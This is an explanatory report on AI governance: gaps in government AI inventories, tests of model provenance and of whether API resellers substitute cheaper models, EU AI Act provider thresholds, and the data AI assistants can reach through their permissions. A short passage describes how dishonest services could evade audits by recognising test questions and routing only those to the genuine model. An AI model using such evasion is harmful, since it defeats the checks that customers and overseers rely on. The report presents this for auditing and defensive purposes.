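Changing definitions caused some of the problems. In 2023, federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model (a statistical formula that predicts one quantity from others), however simple. The 2024 guidance dropped this requirement, so an IRS office could have added a model one year and removed it the next without changing the model itself. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands avoid part of this difficulty because their public registers cover government algorithms whether or not they count as AI, though officials still have to decide which algorithms matter enough to register.

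Tools were also left out because staff did not know they had to report them. IRS policy required all AI to be listed in the internal inventory, but the policy, the agency-wide requests for new entries and the presentations to staff did not explicitly mention contracted AI or law enforcement. Officials responsible for missing tools told GAO that they knew about the agency's AI governance process but not that it covered their contracted tools. The omission mattered because about 80% of the uses the IRS did list involved a contract in some way.

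In the ID.me case, by contrast, officials said they had not known that the company was using AI, so a clearer instruction to report contracted AI would not have helped them. They would have needed the vendor to tell them or a colleague to check.

As of May 2025, the IRS purchasing office had not reviewed existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of documents unexamined. Its officials said keyword searches can fail because contracts usually describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology, but an official who had tested such searches thought they were feasible. The IRS already owned contract-management software that used AI to search the full text of contracts, and had listed it in its AI inventory.

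In early 2025 the agency's AI governance team, which maintained the inventory, lost more than three quarters of its employees and contractors. It suspended its quality reviews, which required a meeting with the people responsible for each AI use, and began accepting entries that gave only a name, contacts and a business unit. The team's officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. This was sensible for such a short-staffed team, because a name and a contact at least allow someone to ask questions later.

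The staff cuts explain the blank fields in inventory entries better than they explain the systems missing from the inventory. Most of the delays in listing older uses happened before 2025, as did the failure to tell staff that contracted AI belonged in the inventory. Rehiring the team would restore the reviews, but checking submitted entries would still not reveal tools that staff had left out.

### The dispute over what counts as one use

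The IRS and GAO also disagreed about how to count uses of the same AI tool. The IRS had built a tool to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose taxpayers for audit based on their risk of noncompliance. The IRS kept all three uses in one inventory entry, arguing that they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries so that each new use would have its own start date, assessment of risks and benefits, and decision on whether it was high-impact.

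GAO has the better argument, because an error in a research sample mainly distorts a study, while an error in the other two units can subject a taxpayer to an unnecessary audit. A single inventory entry makes it easy to apply the risk assessment for the research use to the other two.

The second dispute concerned a tool that translates old computer code into a modern language and a chatbot that answers questions about the code. The IRS listed them as one use because programmers use both in the same workflow, and its definition allows one use to contain several models. The project team confirmed that the two tools work independently, so GAO concluded that they should be listed separately. This dispute matters less than the first, since both tools serve the same programmers. But both disputes show that an inventory's total depends partly on what its compilers count as one use, so comparing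 two agencies' totals is a poor way to tell which uses more AI.

An incomplete or poorly used inventory also costs the agency money through duplicated work. GAO found that five IRS business units had at least six AI uses, from different vendors, that extracted data from paper tax forms. In another case, two units had each developed a tool to find audit issues on the same tax form. Officials in one unit said they might have avoided the work if they had known about the other tool sooner.

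### An agency that believed it had nothing to report

The Small Business Administration, which helps small companies get loans and win contracts, published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, attributes this to different failures in different years.

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine-learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, but officials believed that the agency had no AI it needed to report for 2021 to 2023. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer, who runs the agency's IT. The SBA introduced a central submission form in 2024, which produced an internal list of 21 AI uses at various stages.

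The SBA promised on its website to publish an AI inventory by December 2024 but never did, even though it had already done the harder work of finding its AI. Officials could not explain why. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the key decisions or procedures.

The SBA released its first public AI inventory on 12 March 2026, about two months late. It listed seven uses, all with operational dates in 2025, but officials said they were still at an early stage and had no end users. Either the dates or the officials' description must be misleading, and someone who read only the inventory would probably conclude that the systems were running.

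In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that the inventory did not include a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed with the data company Palantir in January 2026. If the pilot began with that contract, it may have started too late for an inventory of 2025 uses, and its absence would be weak evidence that the inventory was incomplete. More seriously, the inspector general and SBA managers disagreed about whether the pilot was high-impact. The inspector general considered it high-impact because it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a better process to identify high-impact uses.

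### Homeland Security's internal and public lists

The best-documented gap at the Department of Homeland Security, which handles immigration enforcement, border control and airport screening, is between the AI uses it knew about and those it published. In February 2025, its inspector general found that it had initially left 66 uses out of mandatory reporting. They included facial recognition at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). All 66 were on the department's internal inventory, but it had excluded them from the public one without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

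Records that advocacy groups obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit suggest the same pattern. Lawfare reports that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23. Some of the other 19 may have been exempt, and some may be among the inspector general's 66, so the two figures should not be added.

In a review of the department's AI for cybersecurity, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the inventory was not AI, and that the department did not check whether entries were correctly labelled.

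Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active ones in 2024, with more detail on each. The January 2026 edition included Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection began using in May 2025 to identify people, according to the news site FedScoop. EconoTimes reports that GAO found the required information in that edition. But a complete entry can still contain little information. Asked whether it monitors Mobile Fortify for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered that it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols" and gave no results.

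The July 2026 update raised a different problem. Agencies had until 3 April to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses or stop using them. The department published its completed risk sections months later, along with several changes of status that affected which duties applied. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) gives these examples:

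- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and erased the risk information it had already entered.
- ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status, although the department had said it became operational in September 2025. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices.
- ICE changed a translation tool for immigration interviews from "pre-deployment" to "deployed" and gave June 2025 as the start date. The public inventory had therefore failed to show a working high-impact system for about a year.
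- The department deleted an airport-security assistant, in use since December 2024, without explanation. Guidance from the White House budget office (OMB) requires agencies to report uses they ended within the past year, so ending the tool would not by itself justify removing the entry.

Not every change weakened the inventory. The department explained why it had downgraded a database search tool for visa applications, and it raised an airport screening tool to high-impact. Reclassification can also be correct, since the people running a system learn more about it over time. But outsiders cannot tell whether a department is correcting a mistake or trying to avoid the safeguards unless it gives a written reason.

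*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The missed April deadline supports this conclusion on timeliness. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a new provision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including the bans on certain uses. A waiver cannot cancel the duty to keep an inventory, which comes from federal law, but it could weaken the internal rules that determine what officials do with the systems listed.

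### New York State's first inventory

New York State published its first AI inventory on 30 December 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public, with 19 programs between them (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*). The other agencies did not necessarily break the rules. The inventory excluded purely internal tools, some agencies may have had nothing to report, and others may have asked to withhold an entry for privacy or safety reasons. The state has not said how many entries it withheld. The director of the state's IT office, which collected the reports, said he could only guess why the list was so short.

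Comparing the list with other public records shows that it was incomplete:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles reported two AI tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud.
- State contract records show that two agencies use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. The homeland security agency reported it and the State Police did not.
- At least seven county social services departments use AI chatbots, and none of these appeared. One county said it had not taken part and would do so in the next round.

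The state comptroller had predicted this result in an April 2025 audit report, which found that the guidance was inadequate, that training was "non-existent", and that the inventory would not identify every use. The IT office had revised its policy in March in response to the findings, but agencies could still reasonably disagree about what "directly" affecting the public means. For example, a program that sets the order in which officials read permit applications is internal software, but it also determines how long applicants wait.

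The rules also leave out AI that the state pays for but does not run. The state's criminal justice agency funds police technology in the counties, and local forces have used the money for AI licence-plate readers. The agency told Zou that it does not track or evaluate its grant recipients' use of AI. The agency itself does not appear in the inventory because the IT office decided that none of the agency's own products met the state's definition of AI.

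### Unknown, unreported and exempt systems

To someone reading a public inventory, every missing system looks the same. The audits show that systems go missing for very different reasons.

| Missing from a list | Who knew about it | Why it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| ID.me's identity checks at the IRS | Officials knew the service but not that it used AI | Nobody recognised it as AI |
| The SBA's fraud model from 2021 | The staff who worked with it | The compilers asked only within the IT office |
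| Criminal-investigation tools at the IRS | The unit that used them | Officials did not realise that contracted tools counted, and may also have wanted to protect sensitive information |
| The SBA's 21 uses in 2024 | The staff who compiled the internal list | The agency did not publish the list and has no record of why |
| 66 uses at Homeland Security | The department, which had them on its internal list | The department left them out of public reporting without formal justification |
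| 65 of the 126 IRS uses in June 2025 | The IRS, which had them on its internal list | The rules allowed the IRS to withhold sensitive uses and certain research |

Only in the first case is it clear that the responsible officials did not know they were using AI. In the others, somebody in the organisation knew, but the information did not reach the compilers or they did not publish it. Better instructions and a wider round of questions would probably have caught the SBA's fraud model, but would not have helped with Homeland Security's 66 uses, which the department had already found.

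These cases can't show how common each reason is. Auditors find missing systems by reading documents and interviewing officials, which works best for systems that somebody can describe. AI that nobody in an agency has recognised is also hard for auditors to find, so the audits probably undercount it.

An agency can exempt AI uses from publication and still keep track of them. The IRS, for example, could withhold more than half of its uses from the public while keeping them on its internal list. For especially sensitive investigative tools, GAO suggested a brief entry in the general inventory and a more detailed one in a separate, restricted list. An agency could also publish the number of uses it has withheld without describing them, so the public could tell whether a short list meant few uses or many withheld ones.

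### What has improved

The audits have led to corrections. The IRS began adding two ID.me uses to its inventory and accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations. Its February 2026 policy sets out when AI from outside suppliers counts and how to treat sensitive uses, and it restores expert review for high-impact systems. Homeland Security has carried out GAO's recommendation to check whether inventory entries are really AI, so GAO has closed it.

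Federal purchasing rules that took effect in late 2025 may help with the hardest cases by directing agencies to require vendors, where appropriate, to disclose their use of AI. IRS officials expect this to improve what they know about their suppliers. But in May 2025 the purchasing office had not yet created a process for identifying AI in new contracts, and the rules do not provide for searching the thousands of old ones.

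New York's progress is mixed. The IT office says it has given agencies more documentation and training. But in June 2026 it revised the policy to apply the reporting duty to "state agencies" instead of "state entities", and it has not clarified whether bodies such as New York City's transit authority must report. The office plans to publish the second inventory on 30 December 2026.

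## Tracing which model is inside a system and where it came from

An inventory entry for a recruitment tool can include the product, the vendor and the responsible manager but list the model only as "vendor's AI". To identify the model, an organisation needs model provenance, which is a record of the model and version in a system, the earlier models from which that model was developed, and who made each of them.

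A record of which models a system contains and where they came from matters most when someone finds a fault in a model that other models or products are built on. If researchers find that a popular model scores job applicants lower for being older, every company that uses AI has to work out which of its products contain that model or one derived from it. Where a model came from also determines which licence terms apply and, under the EU's AI Act, sometimes whether a company counts as the model's provider.

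### From the first developer to the employer

Suppose a developer trains a language model and publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. A second company fine-tunes the model for a particular task by training it further on job advertisements and CVs. A researcher merges the result with another model by combining their weights. A software vendor compresses the merged model to run on cheaper hardware and builds it into a recruitment product. An employer using the product then switches on a function labelled "smart ranking". Some chains of development also include distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one.

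| Step | What happens | What later users may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| First training | A developer trains a model from scratch | How much computing power and what data the developer used |
| Fine-tuning | Another company trains the model further | Which version that company started from, and whether the original safety tests still hold |
| Merging | Someone combines the weights of several models | The full list of parents and their licence terms |
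| Compression | Someone stores the weights less precisely to save memory | Whether published test results describe the full or the compressed version |
| Distillation | A developer trains a new model on an older model's answers | Which model supplied the answers |
| Product | A vendor adds its own instructions and interface | The model's name and version, and when the vendor replaces it |
| Use | An employer switches the function on | Anything the vendor leaves out of its documents |

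Most of these losses are avoidable, because the person who carried out each step usually knew the missing fact but did not write it down or pass it on. Distillation is the hardest step to reconstruct afterwards, because the new model may contain none of the old model's weights.

Models with two or more rounds of derivation account for only 7% of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). But download counts do not show how many customers use a model inside a commercial product, and a model that a large vendor downloads once can reach thousands of employers.

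### Hashes, signatures and version names

A company that holds a copy of a model file can compute its hash, a short string of characters derived from the contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single digit changes the hash completely. If the hash of the vendor's file matches the one the developer published, the vendor is using an exact copy. A developer can also sign the hash with a private cryptographic key, which lets anyone confirm who released the file.

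These checks take little effort and are practically certain, but they work only for exact copies. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, and the new hash bears no relation to the old one. Similarly, if the company that fine-tuned the recruitment model signs its file, the employer can confirm that the file came from that company, but the signature doesn't show where the company got the original.

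Many organisations reach the model through an online programming interface (API), so they have no file to check and have to rely on a name. Some names, such as the dated "gpt-5-2025-08-07", refer to a fixed version. Others are aliases that the provider can redirect to a new model. During 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek served several successive versions of its V3 model under the name "deepseek-chat". If an employer had tested the model in spring and written that name in its inventory, the entry would still have been correct in winter, but the test results would have described a model it no longer used.

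The legal idea of a model is just as broad. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Providers therefore don't need a new set of documents for every update, but they must keep the existing set current. This also means that what is legally the same model can behave differently for a deployer from one month to the next. Deployers could address most of this problem by recording the dated version, where one exists, and requiring the vendor by contract to announce changes.

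### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a page where developers describe what a model is for, how it performed in tests and what they made it from. On Hugging Face, part of the card is a set of fields that software can read, including the licence, the base model and the training datasets. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose base-model field lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its developer, Arcee AI, also describes it as a distilled version of the larger 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which the field does not list. A program that reads only that field therefore misses one of the two models from which SuperNova-Lite was made.

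An AI bill of materials is a standard file that lists a system's models, datasets and software, with their versions and licences. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both were first designed to list software components and later added fields for AI models. If vendors supplied such a file with every product, an employer could search the files for a faulty base model in minutes.

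But a standard format does not supply missing facts. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated bills of materials from Hugging Face's records and left missing fields empty, because any gap on a model's page becomes a gap in its bill.

Those gaps are large. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 models on the site, of which 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% name a training dataset. The first figure somewhat overstates the gap, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. Most of the models also seem to have few users, as only 7.7% have received a "like". But the study also found that 93.4% of 6,664 models in its sample of AI supply chains had no licence file.

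A model without a licence file may still have a licence label, which the uploader chooses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that licences tend to shift from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones as developers build on each other's models. Model cards also tend to get shorter and more often come from templates. A vendor that reads only the latest label could therefore miss a restriction that an earlier developer imposed. It is hard to measure how often this happens. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) follows licences only through models that declare their training data, and those models may comply better or worse than the rest.

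*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study with a more alarming result, that 96% of 1.82 million models had at least one critical documentation field missing or wrong. That figure counts a model with one blank field the same as a model with no documentation, so it shows that complete records are rare but not how bad the typical record is.

Researchers can recover some lost facts about a model from its own files. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) fills in missing metadata by combining whatever metadata exists with the configuration file, which describes the model's internal structure. Developers reuse a small number of base designs, so the structure often narrows down the model's family. It is weaker evidence of the exact parent model, because many models share a design and differ only in their weights.

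Disclosure is patchy among major developers too, not only among the small projects that make up most of Hugging Face. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, so it does not prove that any given developer became more secretive. The spread is more informative, since IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business. Training data and training compute (the number of calculations used in training) were among the subjects developers disclosed least about.

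### Testing whether one model descends from another

Where records are missing or doubtful, an organisation can compare how models behave. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model tends to answer like its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test based on this similarity, which requires only sending text to the models and reading their output.

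The tester sends the same random prompts to the examined model and the suspected parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token (a word or piece of a word). Prompts such as "To be or not to" are useless because almost every model would continue them the same way. The tester then compares the examined model with control models, which do similar work but are known not to be its ancestors. The tester concludes that the examined model descends from the suspected parent only if the two match significantly more often than the examined model matches any control.

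Suppose the recruitment model and its suspected parent agree on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest of ten controls agrees with the recruitment model on 350. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a lead this large less than once in a thousand tries. Because any of the ten comparisons could be a fluke, the test uses stricter thresholds than the usual 0.05, starting at 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 for the clearest difference. All ten comparisons pass even that threshold, so the test finds that the recruitment model descends from the suspected parent. If the closest control had agreed on 400 prompts, chance would produce the suspected parent's lead nearly one time in five, and the test would not find descent.

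Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on two collections of popular Hugging Face models, more than 600 in total, to see which models were derived from others. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parent-child links it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, almost every reported link was real.

With more prompts, the test found more true descendants, but it also began to pick up similarities between unrelated models, which lowered its precision. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision on the more varied collection fell below 10%, so more than nine in ten reported descents were false. A company that ran the test with a few convenient controls could easily accuse an innocent supplier. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree reduces the number needed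 from 3,000 to about 500.

None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models that companies use now, so the method may not be as accurate on those. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy retraining or deliberate disguise can hide a parent, and they did not test the method against developers who know how it works. The test is therefore better suited to an honest supplier with poor records than to a dishonest one.

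Merged models need a different procedure because they have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing a list of candidates for a significantly similar model, setting it aside, and repeating until the test finds no more. The resulting set includes all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence. It can contain only models on the tester's list, so a parent that its developer never released will not appear.

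### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A company that buys access to a named model over the internet cannot see which model answers, so the service could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for such substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell them. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used for 187 academic papers, and tested three on eight models each.

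The study's main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into numbers, and looks for the closest match in a database of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one the service had named. For example, one supposed GPT-4o-mini looked like the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers tested LLMmap on six services they set up themselves, three serving the official model and three serving a known substitute. LLMmap was right in 96% of trials. It wrongly flagged 3% of the trials with the official model and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing, which checks whether a service's answers follow the same statistical distribution as the official model's, was right in 88.33% of trials and missed 18.67% of the substitutions.

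An error rate of 3% is far too low to explain 11 failures out of 24, but not all of the failures look like fraud. In four of them, the test matched the service to a larger or newer model than the one named, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that swap. The test may have confused closely related models, or the reseller may have routed requests carelessly. For GPT-5 at two services, the closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the answers were much further from that match than the official GPT-5's answers were from theirs. The actual substitute could be a model missing from the database, so the test is better evidence that something is wrong than of which model replaced GPT-5.

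A correct match does not guarantee normal behaviour either. All three resellers passed the LLMmap check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% through Google's official service to about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but shortened answers or changed settings might produce such a drop even if the model had not been substituted. A hospital would need to test performance on its own tasks even if it were sure of the model's identity.

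The 45.83% figure covers only these three resellers, so it can't be applied to companies that buy from a model's developer or a large cloud provider. Where substitution is uncommon, a large share of even a good test's alarms will be false. If a company tests 100 services and 5 of them substitute models, at LLMmap's error rates it would get about 5 correct alarms and 3 false ones. After an alarm, a company should question the vendor and test again before cancelling a contract.

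A dishonest service can also try to evade the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a service might recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers services that send a random share of requests to a different model, or run a compressed version without telling customers. Secure hardware that lets a customer verify remotely which model is running would be harder to evade, but the service has to install it.

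Both kinds of test work best with direct access to a model that answers in free text. The employer in the earlier example sees only a ranked list of applicants, which gives a tool such as LLMmap nothing to analyse. For most deployers, a contractual right to know the model's name and version is more useful than a statistical test, though the vendor could use such a test on its own suppliers' models.

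### What buyers know about their models

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) has some of the best survey evidence, because a regulator collected it, not a vendor. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority received answers from 118 firms. Among those that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The firms attributed their partial understanding mainly to third-party models, which they understood less well than models they had developed themselves.

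A bank may be unable to explain a model's answers even if it knows the exact version, so partial understanding does not necessarily mean that provenance is missing. But the firms' explanation suggests that suppliers hold information the firms lack, and the firms were becoming more dependent on suppliers. Third parties supplied a third of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. In human resources, the share was 65%. Among firms using AI, 84% had a person accountable for it, a much larger share than understood the technology.

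These answers are now two years old. The 2026 survey closed on 31 July, and Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) says results are expected by the end of the year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of surveyed financial firms ran internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside developers, and that 56% of surveyed regulators placed opaque models among the top risks. The Cambridge survey covers different firms in 151 jurisdictions and asked different questions, so it cannot show whether the British figure of 46% has changed.

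A model's origin has also become a national security question in the United States. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were widely adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

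A contractor could comply with such a ban only if it knew which models its suppliers had built on. The ban would also need to define "Chinese model", because an American company might fine-tune one and sell it under an American name, or distil one into a new model that contains none of the original weights. If the ban covered models derived from Chinese ones, officials could check a suspected fine-tuned model with a test like the one by Nikolić and colleagues, which is most precise when the tester has a particular parent model in mind. Distilled models would be harder to check, and contractors would probably have to rely on their suppliers' word.

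### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) limits this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

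Suppose the original developer used 6 × 10²⁴ operations and another company modifies the model with 1.5 × 10²⁴. The line is at a third of the original figure:

6 × 10²⁴ / 3 = 2 × 10²⁴

The change stays below the line, so the company does not become the provider.

Now suppose the company cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then replace the original figure with a fixed one. For a model without systemic risk this is 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission generally presumes that a model is general-purpose:

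10²³ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²²

The same change is now 45 times the limit, and the company becomes a provider because it doesn't know one number about somebody else's model. If the original counted as a model with systemic risk, the fixed figure would be 10²⁵ and the limit about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the change would again fall below the limit. The company therefore also has to know how the law classifies the original.

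It may be able to estimate the missing number. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens gives 6 × 10²⁴. The guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so the true figure could be as low as 4.2 × 10²⁴. The threshold would then drop to 1.4 × 10²⁴, and the change would exceed it.

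The original developer need not tell the company modifying its model how much compute was used to train it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation that developers keep for the authorities covers computing resources. The documentation for companies that build on the model covers its parameters and the type and origin of its training data, but the FAQ doesn't mention compute or the amount of data. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from supplying this documentation, although anyone can download and modify their models. The modifying company's legal status can therefore depend on a compute figure that only the original developer and the regulator are entitled to see.

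A company that crosses the threshold becomes a provider, but it has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. The guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could read the Act differently. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, so a company that wrongly assumes it is below the threshold risks a penalty.

The one-third test can also leave gaps in a model's history. Three companies in succession could each add 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to the model in the example. Their combined additions would equal three quarters of the original training compute, yet under the indicative test none would become a provider or have to document its changes as one.

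## Knowing what data an AI system can reach

An employer that knows which model its recruitment software uses may still not know what data the software can use. A system's data reach includes the data developers used to build it, the data it can read while running, and the data it can store or pass on. A company may know one of these well and the others hardly at all. For example, the vendor might describe the training data in detail, while nobody has checked which folders the product can search.

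Several legal duties under the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depend on knowing what data an AI system can reach. The GDPR is the EU's law on information about identifiable people, and it applies whether or not a system counts as AI.

| Part of data reach | Examples in recruitment software | Duties that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Data the system was built from | Old CVs and hiring decisions in the training data | AI Act Art. 10: providers must know where the data came from and examine it for gaps and bias |
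| Data it can read while running | Applications, staff files, recruiters' mailboxes | GDPR Art. 30: records of what personal data the organisation processes and why; Art. 35: impact assessments for high-risk processing |
| Data it stores or passes on | Rankings, chat histories, logs, copies on the vendor's servers | GDPR Art. 15: giving people a copy of their data; Art. 17: erasing it |

The boundaries are not strict, because a request for access or erasure can also concern training data. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so companies already have duties under it for every assistant that handles personal data, while Article 10 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

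### Where training data came from

Developers often train models on public datasets that other people have copied, combined and republished several times. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets, in 44 widely used collections, back to their sources. More than 70% had no licence specified on the sites that host them. Of the Hugging Face licence labels checked, 66% put the dataset in a different category of permitted use from the one its author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

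The team cut the share of unspecified licences from 72% to 30% by searching papers and code repositories. Most of the missing licence information was therefore recorded somewhere, but not alongside the data.

A later audit by the initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), found that the same loss of information occurs earlier, between the source content and the datasets. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. As with models, the latest licence can omit an earlier restriction. The 80% figure measures lost information rather than infringement, because whether a restriction on the source binds someone who trains a model on it is a separate legal question.

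Copyright notices also often disappear when developers train a model on a dataset. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, only 27.59% of models kept the copyright notice of a training dataset that had a complete one.

Licences are an imperfect guide to what Article 10 requires, because a dataset with a flawless licence can still contain almost no older job applicants. But a provider cannot judge whether records suit its purpose without knowing who collected them and from whom, and these audits suggest that many developers would have to reconstruct that history.

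Organisations that use AI also need a way to check the quality of its data. In 2023 New York State's comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in a sample of New York City agencies. According to the news site Smart Cities Dive, the comptroller's August 2026 follow-up found that the city's technology office had still not finished its procedures for ensuring data quality. The city also lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), so it could not check the data behind all of them.

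### How permissions add up

An assistant needs an account to read a company's data. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main arrangements in Microsoft 365. With delegated permissions, an application acts for the person who has signed in and can read only what that person can. With application permissions, it has its own identity, often called a service account, and may be able to read data across the whole organisation no matter who is using it. The two can differ by one word in a settings page. "User.Read" lets an application read the signed-in user's profile, and "User.Read.All" lets it read everybody's.

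Assistants also call tools, such as programs that look up an order or send an email, and a tool may have its own account. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard under which each tool server sets its own access rules. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that some servers make no access checks, while many check once and then keep the credentials without tying them to a particular caller. A later user could then use access that somebody else obtained.

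The system's reach while running is the union of everything these accounts can read, counting each item once.

Suppose a company introduces an assistant to answer staff questions about personnel policy, and its documentation declares that the assistant uses 2,000 files. The assistant searches with the permissions of whoever asks the question. Company-wide links, which colleagues created over the years and forgot, let a typical employee open another 9,000 files. The assistant can also call a customer-service tool, whose service account reads 1,500 customer records that the employee could not open. If no item appears twice, the real reach is:

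2,000 + 9,000 + 1,500 = 12,500 items

The declared files are 16% of that. A careful review of the employee's own permissions would find 11,000 items but none of the customer records. An impact assessment based on the documentation would miss both the linked files and the customer records, and the people who wrote it would have no reason to suspect a gap.

The total can also change when nobody modifies the assistant. If a manager shares a folder of 3,000 files with the whole company, the total rises to 15,500 the same day. The total differs between employees too, so an assessment should cover the accounts with the widest access as well as a typical one.

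Even this sum can be too low when several agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may have the authority to approve access for somebody else, or may influence another agent that has access. If the personnel assistant can ask a payroll agent questions, it can reach salary data even though none of the 12,500 items is a salary file. A review that checks each permission separately would miss this indirect access.

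### Restricted files in workplace assistants

The best-documented cases concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's files and email. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. However, many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended. Microsoft describes such oversharing as one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) cites a November 2024 report that customers had found Copilot could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails.

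Those permissions were usually wrong long before Copilot arrived. They did little harm because an employee would have needed hours to find anything sensitive, but an assistant can find it quickly. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to staff who should not have had it. Bargury gave no number, and Zenity sells more when companies worry about this, but the mechanism is simple enough that such cases are probably common.

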